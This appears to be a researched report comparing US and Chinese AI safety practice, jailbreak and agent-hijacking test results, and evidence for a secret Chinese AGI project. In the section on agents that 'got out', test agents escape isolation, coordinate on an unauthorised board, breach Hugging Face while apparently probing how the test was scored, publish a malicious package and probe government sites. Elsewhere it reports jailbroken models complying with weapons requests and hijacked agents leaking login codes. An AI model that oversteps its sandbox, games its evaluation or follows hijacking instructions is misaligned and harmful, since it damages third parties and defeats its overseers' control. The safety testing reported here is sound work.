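China has a published framework of the kind promised in Seoul, but it comes from a research institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote it with Concordia AI and released it in 2025. The framework is based on what the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law", which says that capability and safety should advance at the same pace, following the 45-degree line on a graph with one on each axis.

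The framework sets two thresholds for each kind of risk: a yellow line that serves as an early warning, and a red line that marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable. Developers can release a model below the yellow line, in the green zone, as usual and keep monitoring it. If a model crosses the yellow line, they should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both. Assessors place a model by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause the harm, and whether the model has the abilities to make that harm possible.

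In July 2025 the laboratory published results for models from both China and the United States. It tested them in seven areas:

- In cyberattack and uncontrolled AI research, no model crossed the yellow line.
- In self-replication and strategic deception, most models stayed in the green zone, but some reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) were in the yellow zone.
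- In persuasion and manipulation, most models were in the yellow zone because they were good at changing people's minds.
- In biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.
- It also tested for collusion, in which several AI agents work together to cause harm.

No model crossed a red line in any area. These results are now old, and the cyberattack finding in particular is weak evidence about a model like GLM-5.3. Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform with its own thresholds, and launched a second version in July 2026. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

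The Shanghai framework shows that Chinese researchers can do serious work on catastrophic risk and are willing to publish it. It does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, which would have to adopt it or write their own frameworks.

The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The British institute has its own technical staff, who test models before release. The Chinese association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state-backed academy that tested the 15 models. Its members test models under their own names, and the association itself is not a testing authority. So far it has mainly spoken for China abroad and brought experts together. At the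 2025 World AI Conference, for example, it hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

### How the companies score

For the index, seven outside experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The top mark is 4.3. The table shows the overall grades and those for two of the six areas, and counts Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it.

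| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
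| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies score 1.78 on average and the three Chinese companies 0.74. The gap between two of the American companies, Anthropic and xAI, is about twice as large. The Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, where scores depend heavily on what a company publishes. Zhipu and Alibaba do better on current harms, which includes benchmark results and past incidents, and both score higher than Meta and xAI there.

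The grades probably exaggerate the difference in actual testing. Answering the institute's own survey is one of the 37 indicators, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that xAI and Mistral did not answer it either. But unanswered surveys probably do not explain the whole gap, since Zhipu did answer and confirmed that no outsider had tested its model before release.

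### American practice

The next table compares what leading developers in the two countries do. Most of the entries draw on the institute's evidence.

| | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks, but few of the thresholds are numerical | Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have none |
| System cards | Detailed results on weapons, hacking and autonomy; thinner at xAI | Technical reports with little or nothing on dangerous capabilities |
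| Outside evaluators | Four of the five companies used them before release | Zhipu used none; Alibaba and DeepSeek mention none |
| Legal duties | State laws on publishing frameworks and risk assessments; no federal equivalent | Compulsory content tests and registration; no compulsory tests for catastrophic risks |
| Incident disclosure | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several intrusions in 2026, some of them months late | One known agent incident at Alibaba; official guidance sorts incidents into four levels of severity |

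Outside evaluation is limited, even in America. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.5 model to American and British government testers and to several specialist firms, but OpenAI's own staff were already using the model widely before they finished. None of the nine companies in the index had independent experts check its own safety evaluations.

The two countries also impose different kinds of legal duties. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outsiders took part. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. These laws require companies to report their findings but do not set standards that models must pass, whereas China sets such standards for other risks. The American government can still intervene in individual cases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control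 powers to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security.

American companies have also been weakening their safety promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges.

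These changes make beliefs about rivals matter. If a company's promise to pause depends on what its competitors do, assuming that Chinese laboratories run no checks gives it a reason to relax its own. That assumption is harder to challenge when Chinese companies keep their tests secret. The competitor could equally be American, as Anthropic's closest rivals are.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Like the Chinese pledge of December 2024, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. But its promise of an outside auditor goes further than anything the Chinese companies signed.

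### When American agents got out

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The attack helped prompt Amodei's essay. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

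Hugging Face then had trouble getting help from American models because their safeguards blocked its requests. It used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate, according to Axios.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

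The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches both happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which are a kind of safety check. A laboratory that never tested its models for hacking would have avoided these accidents, but it would also have learned less about what its models could do. The longer list of American incidents therefore does not prove that Chinese laboratories are more careful. Nobody has publicly tied a Chinese developer's agents to an intrusion on this scale, though Schaefer's point about official secrecy applies here too.

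## How do the safeguards of Chinese models hold up when outsiders test them?

Chinese companies publish little about their own safety tests, but outsiders can test the finished models without the companies' help. DeepSeek's models have done badly in most of these tests since early 2025. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had mixed results, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models resisted attack better than every closed American model in one comparison. Results vary about as much among Chinese developers as among American ones.

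Most of the tests measure harmful compliance, the share of dangerous requests that a model helps with. Testers usually make the requests plainly first and then try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A model that refuses every plain request can still comply almost every time when testers use a jailbreak.

### DeepSeek

The best-known test comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of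 the three DeepSeek models.

CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an AI agent working for one person follows malicious instructions from somebody else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to pass on users' login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for American models. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The tests all took place in a simulated environment.

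Cisco had reached a similar conclusion about R1 eight months before CAISI. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reported that every jailbreak attempt on the model succeeded. Cisco worked with the University of Pennsylvania and took its requests from HarmBench, a public collection, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The researchers also tested models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Cisco had recently bought an AI security firm, so it had a commercial reason to draw attention to weak models.

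DeepSeek's 2026 flagship had much the same weakness. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused every plain request, but under three different attacks it complied with 98 to 100 per cent. One of those attacks had already circulated publicly for an earlier DeepSeek model. The team didn't say how many requests it used. It also had no American model for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether Chinese models are weaker than American ones.

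V4-Pro refused every harmful request made plainly. A model is unlikely to do that unless its developer has trained it to, so DeepSeek evidently does some safety work, but a determined user could get around that training. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that another DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, gave harmful answers to 11.67 per cent of requests even without an attack, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude models was close to zero.

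### What 94 per cent against 8 per cent shows

In CAISI's tests with the jailbreak, R1-0528 helped with 94% of malicious requests, compared with an average of 8% for the American models. Differences in how well the developers trained their models to refuse may not account for the whole gap of 86 percentage points.

However, the models probably ran under different conditions. A company that hosts a model can add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, but someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. CAISI could run DeepSeek's models on its own servers because their weights are public. Ticong writes that CAISI also ran the American models from local weights, but the public cannot download GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, so CAISI almost certainly used hosted services for them.

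As a hypothetical example, if the American models would have helped with 30 of the 100 requests without filters, and filters blocked 22 of those, then filters would account for 22 requests of the 86-request gap and training for the other 64. DeepSeek's own service may also have filters, which a test on downloaded weights would miss.

CAISI's figures show that a criminal who downloads R1-0528 and uses that jailbreak will get help nearly every time, while one who tries it on the American models will usually fail. They don't show how often DeepSeek's own chatbot would help him, or how large the gap would be if all the models ran without filters.

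Two other pieces of evidence suggest that filters explain only a small part of the gap. Struppek and colleagues tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official hosted service, and it still complied almost every time. They used a later model and different attacks, so their result isn't directly comparable with CAISI's, but any filters on the service clearly did little. The second piece of evidence is gpt-oss, an American model whose weights anyone can download, so CAISI could run it without filters. Ticong reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 per cent of requests. If CAISI included gpt-oss in that part of the test, it complied with at most 12 per cent.

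### Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more favourable to a Chinese developer and clearer about the test conditions. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them without added filters. It tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus through cloud services, with the safeguards the public gets. CAISI warned that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

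For the cyber part of the test, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It put them to each model directly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Thirty requests is a small sample, so even a model that refused all of them could plausibly comply with up to about 10 per cent of such requests.

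GLM-5.2 complied much more often when requests didn't mention a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, and it never refused. Security researchers do this sort of work legitimately. A company can limit such help to trusted customers on its own service, but it can't do so when people run the model themselves.

GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were accurate, so we can't tell from the result how much they would help someone make a weapon.

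In the hijacking tests, GLM-5.2 did far better than DeepSeek's models had a year earlier. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each scenario, and none of the chosen attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks developed specifically for the model being tested, though not as long as closed American models.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's government testing body, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive cyber operations. The testers used 41 tasks based on browser vulnerabilities and a simulated attack on a company network. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack without human help,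 although the network had no active defenders.

The two institutes switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full abilities. Their results therefore show that K3 is less capable than the best American models, but not whether it is more likely to comply with an attacker's requests.

Results for Moonshot's earlier models depend heavily on the test. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, the average rate of harmful answers from Kimi K2 rose from 1.33 per cent on plain requests to 18 per cent under attack. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, stayed below 1 per cent in both cases. But *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study built on a Chinese set of safety questions, judged 28.43 per cent of Kimi K2.5's 9,415 answers unsafe. Those answers were to both plain and altered questions. The two studies used different questions and definitions of harm.

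*Who Judges the Judges?* compared four Chinese models and found large differences in safety. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers 23.63 per cent of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and M2.5, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, gave them much less often. These two models also refused more questions, including some harmless ones, but their higher refusal rates did not fully explain the difference in safety.

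### What open weights change

All these tests measure how well a model resists prompts. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can also alter it until it no longer refuses, even if it resists every known jailbreak. This is true of both Chinese and American open-weight models. CAISI therefore treats its results for such models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

The developer can't recall a released model, so it can't repair it either. If somebody finds a serious weakness in a hosted model, the company can change the model or add a filter for every customer, but copies on other people's computers stay as they were. For example, if Moonshot applies its recent curbs on offensive cyber use only to its own service, they won't affect older copies.

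A company also has no way to monitor people who run its model privately. On its public service, Chinese rules require it to watch what users type and suspend those who keep asking for prohibited material. These safeguards may catch people whose requests the model should have refused but answered, so losing them matters even when the model is well trained.

Outsiders can also use open weights to make a model safer. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. But criminals can still use other versions.

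V4-Pro failed on DeepSeek's own service, where the company controlled access and could have added filters or corrected a known weakness. Not every failure can therefore be attributed to open weights.

### Do American open-weight models do better?

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that DeepSeek's design lets users alter its safety mechanisms. It presents this as a danger particular to DeepSeek, but users can alter the safety mechanisms of OpenAI's gpt-oss too. Only a comparison of open Chinese models with open American ones can show whether nationality makes a difference.

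*aiXamine* (2026) allows such a comparison. It scored models from 0 to 100 on resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, with higher scores for safer models. The table shows selected results, along with results for the attack on which most of the models scored lowest.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Overall score | Hardest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba, China | Open | 99 | 99 |
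| Claude-4.5 | Anthropic, United States | Closed | 98 | 96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | Open | 92 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | Closed | 90 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI, United States | Open | 88 | 72 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI, United States | Closed | 78 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | Google, United States | Closed | 70 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | Open | 52 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, United States | Closed | 51 | 5 |

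American open-weight models do much better than DeepSeek-R1 here, but Alibaba's open model does better still. OpenAI's open models score about the same as its closed GPT-5, and DeepSeek-R1 scores about the same as GPT-4o, a closed American model from the year before. Which company trained a model, and when, seem to matter more than the country it comes from or whether its weights are open.

Near-perfect scores on public tests can be misleading, because developers can train their models on those tests. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude with three open-weight models: the Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek V4, and Nvidia's Nemotron, which is American. All but DeepSeek refused between 96 and 99 per cent of HarmBench's harmful requests. Kimi and Nemotron scored about as well as Claude on the standard tests, but Ubicloud notes that developers have optimised heavily for these.

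For this reason, a newer benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, keeps its attacks secret. Some of the benchmark's authors work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models from China and the United States with 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and reported results for 11 attacks. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 11.08 per cent of plain requests and 18.65 per cent of those that included an attack.

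Most of that increase came from the three smaller models, whose unsafe rate rose by about 21 percentage points, which implies that the five larger ones hardly changed on average. If a small American model is compared with a large Chinese one, a difference caused by size could therefore be wrongly attributed to nationality. Maple and colleagues call the finding tentative because they tested so few models.

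Three of the larger models even gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak, or failed to understand the altered request. The automated graders also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

The average increase of under 8 points is so far from FAR.AI's 98 to 100 per cent because the two teams measured different things. Maple and colleagues averaged the results of many known attacks on several models, while FAR.AI's team tested a single model with attacks suited to it. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a model that does well on average can still be seriously vulnerable.

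### Can one trust an American government test?

CAISI has an obvious interest in the result. It evaluated DeepSeek under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to test Chinese frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The centre's mandate now includes working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's page under the centre's new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, noting that independent measures of capability don't show the widening gap that CAISI reports.

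Such an interest could affect a test even if nobody falsified the results. CAISI chooses which models to compare and keeps many of its test questions private. It ran Chinese models without filters and American models with them, which is defensible because many people will use the models this way, but it favours the American models.

CAISI has also published results that are awkward for its own government. It found GLM-5.2 fairly resistant to jailbreaks and probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, ahead of any American one. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability and cost, but not its safeguards, and reported that the model was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI said it had chosen the benchmarks in advance.

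Other testers have confirmed the main finding about DeepSeek. Cisco published first, and FAR.AI later found a similar weakness in a newer model. Even *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a study from the AI institute of the state-owned operator China Telecom, described DeepSeek-R1 as having widespread vulnerabilities. In its tests, 19 kinds of attack succeeded on average 11 per cent of the time against Claude-3.5 and 28 per cent against GPT-5. None of these teams repeated CAISI's exact test, so their results support its conclusion about DeepSeek but don't confirm its figure of 94 per cent.

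The finding about DeepSeek does not extend to Chinese models in general, as Qwen's results in *aiXamine* show. CAISI itself found that GLM-5.2 usually refused openly malicious cyber requests. CAISI's biology result for that model is harder to check, because the questions are private and the American models had filters.

CAISI's reports also cover political bias, which readers can confuse with weak safeguards. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as American models. In a later CAISI test, answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These results, like the China Media Project's tests of Chinese chatbots, concern censorship, and a heavily censored model may still refuse to help with a weapon.

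Foreign models can also meet China's content rules. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions based on those rules. Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold, including models from the Claude and GPT series.

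## Is there evidence of a secret state project to build advanced AI?

No public evidence shows that China has a secret state laboratory building frontier models. The Chinese government plans, funds and partly owns the AI industry, mostly in the open, and companies train the best Chinese models that outsiders can test. China could probably hide a small project, but one large enough to overtake the leading American laboratories would be much harder to hide.

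### The case for a hidden project

The claim appears most plainly in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a commentator's post about a huge military complex. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The commentator argues that the site has room for the data centre an AGI project would need, and that its role as a command post would provide cover. The commentator acknowledges that a preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that a covert programme would hide such evidence.

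China's past state projects provide a better argument. It built its atomic bomb by 1964 through a national effort called Project 596, and state programmes later helped to produce the Tianhe-1A, for a time the world's fastest computer. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) gives both examples. It is a chapter in the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Since 2016 the Communist Party has been merging scattered state laboratories into fewer institutions under its closer control. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, it also expects civilian technology to serve the armed forces. The commission notes that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does, so a shortage of chips might not stop the state from supplying one favoured project.

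Chinese planners have also been interested in AGI for years. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls it a top-priority project and notes that the 2017 national AI plan already covered general AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. According to CSET, BIGAI's head, Zhu Songchun, told senior state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

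But BIGAI is weak evidence for a hidden frontier model, because it has chosen not to build very large language models. It studies how a system might learn from little data, as brains do. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, describes other leading state-funded institutes that are also trying different approaches, such as having AI learn by acting in physical surroundings. Much of this work is public. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reviewed Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found enough relevant work to conclude that China's stated aim of building AGI was genuine. If one of these approaches succeeded, tests designed for chatbots might miss it, but a serious research programme can be a long way from a working system.

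The newest evidence concerns official control over private laboratories. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Officials had earlier met big technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including some not yet released. Yet laboratory leaders told Graylin at that month's World AI Conference that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing weights. Graylin suggests that the laboratories may not know about the plan, that officials may disagree over it, or that it may be narrower than a general move to closed models. If China did impose the controls, foreigners would learn less about its best systems and could infer less about them from its public models.

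### Who trains China's best models, and who pays

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data to December 2025, the highest-scoring Chinese models came from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all of them companies.

DeepSeek, though, is now partly state-owned. Graylin writes that it has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests on its status as a national champion and on expected state support. Central and local governments are also seeking shares in other start-ups. Companies that want to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers may distrust a firm with a state shareholder.

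The state's share of the money depends on what one counts. Direct government funding was about 20 per cent of research and development spending in both China and the United States in 2021. But the consultancy Rhodium Group estimated that about 60 per cent of all finance for Chinese science and technology came from government-related sources, including tax incentives and off-budget funds. The Chinese state also invests through "guidance funds", which mix public and private capital. CSET researchers cited by the commission found that most of these funds fall short of their aims because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management.

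Much of the state's spending goes on chips and data centres. A national semiconductor fund raised $47.5 billion in 2024, about a third of it from six state-owned investors. Another programme, Eastern Data Western Computing, puts data centres in western provinces where land and electricity are cheap. By June 2024 the government had invested about $6.2 billion in it, and other sources had added more than $28.4 billion. At least 16 local governments have offered companies vouchers for computing time at state-run centres that pool scarce advanced chips. Officials can use their control of these centres to favour one laboratory over another, and in principle to supply a secret one.

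The Chinese state has built at least one language model of its own, which the government announced publicly. A research institute under the Cyberspace Administration trained it on Xi Jinping's political philosophy, and in 2024 only invited users could try it. It draws its answers from a fixed pool of official documents, so it is far from a frontier model.

The "AI Plus" plan, issued by China's State Council in August 2025, is mostly about the use of AI. It sets a target for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach an adoption rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no date for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first, and that it is misleading to describe a two-way race to AGI.

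The Jamestown article instead treats research and adoption as parts of one state-directed project. The two readings overlap, since the government can fund AGI research while putting most of its effort into adoption. Graylin adds that Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Mass adoption also takes a lot of computing power because every user's request runs on a chip, and a country short of chips can't also use those chips for a secret training run.

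### What a secret project would need

A frontier AI project needs chips, electricity, buildings and skilled staff, and each leaves a different kind of trace. Large purchases of chips can show up in company accounts, customs data or smuggling cases. A big data centre needs a substation and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Specialists may leave their jobs with no obvious new employer.

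Some of these traces would be hard to detect. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, so Qian considers chips and memory the real constraint. DeepSeek's small staff suggests that a capable laboratory doesn't need to recruit thousands of people.

The size of the project matters because a large one needs many chips and a lot of power, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision used for training. If each chip achieves 40 per cent of that speed and runs for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ calculations. Training Grok 4 in that time would therefore take about 145,000 chips. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts. Doubling that to allow for the rest of the server, the network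 and cooling brings the total for all the chips to about 200 megawatts.

The table applies the same assumptions to three other models.

| Model | Developer | Estimated calculations | H100 chips for 100 days | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, United States | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19,000 | 27 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 6 |
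| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI rates its estimate for Kimi as likely and the other three as speculative. Each estimate covers the training of a single model, so a whole programme, with its experiments and failed attempts, would need more.

China could easily hide a training run the size of Kimi's, and probably one the size of GPT-5's, inside an ordinary data centre. A run the size of Grok 4's would take a large share of the country's computing power. In 2023 the government put China's total at 197 quintillion calculations a second and aimed for 300 quintillion by 2025. At full speed, 145,000 H100s would provide about half that target. The comparison is crude because the official total mixes AI chips with ordinary servers, may count calculations at a different precision, and probably excludes smuggled chips.

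Smuggling could supply much of what such a project needs. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median would be nearly enough for a training run on Grok 4's scale, but only if most of the chips were as good as an H100 and one buyer got almost all of them, and smugglers sell to many customers.

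A project that relied on Chinese chips would have to be larger. Huawei claimed that its Ascend 910B reached up to 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models, which would make it roughly a quarter as fast as an H100. At that speed, the same run would take nearly 600,000 chips. Huawei has since produced better chips, but practitioners at the 2026 conference described them as about two generations behind the international leaders. They told Graylin that Chinese companies train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware that they access through partners abroad. A state laboratory could hardly do the same in secret without trusting the operators of a foreign data centre not to disclose the project.

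Electricity use alone probably wouldn't reveal a secret project. Chinese data centres used about 200 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 23,000 megawatts, so a 200-megawatt site would add less than 1 per cent. Analysts would have a better chance of spotting the building, unless the government divided the work among several existing data centres. That would slow training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

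### How far behind are Chinese models?

If a secret project were feeding its discoveries to Chinese companies, one might expect their models to match or overtake American ones. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as good as American models only two months old. It did worse on the private tests CAISI included, which developers can't train for.

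DeepSeek's own technical paper says that V4 trails the frontier by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The result covers only open-weight models, and Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish report, describes tests of cyber skills, such as finding security flaws and carrying out attacks. The gap could be larger or smaller in other fields.

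The British institute's joint test with CAISI that month found a clear gap even in hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On the browser vulnerabilities, the strongest models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and K3 did so in none.

Analysts disagree partly because they use different methods to count how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. An analyst can match it to the American model with the next higher or next lower score, or fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers trend lines because the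 other two methods overstate or understate the gap.

The gap looks much smaller when measured in percentages. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These figures can be consistent with a lag of several months, because a small difference in score may take months of work to close. The size of the gap also depends on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one set of competition maths and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a set of abstract puzzles they scored 46 and 79.

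The gap may also be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) put it at up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Could a hidden model be far better than the public ones?

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can use, and a laboratory's best model may not be among them. According to Noahpinion, a newsletter on economics and technology, Anthropic finished training Mythos in January 2026 and began using it internally in February, but didn't release a preview until April because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic has also said it has better models than Mythos in-house. A Chinese laboratory could hold back a model in the same way.

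To overtake the United States, though, a secret Chinese laboratory would also have to beat the models that American companies have not yet released. If public Chinese models trail public American ones by about seven months, and American companies keep their best models private for about three months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the secret laboratory would have to be about ten months ahead of the best public Chinese models just to match the best American ones.

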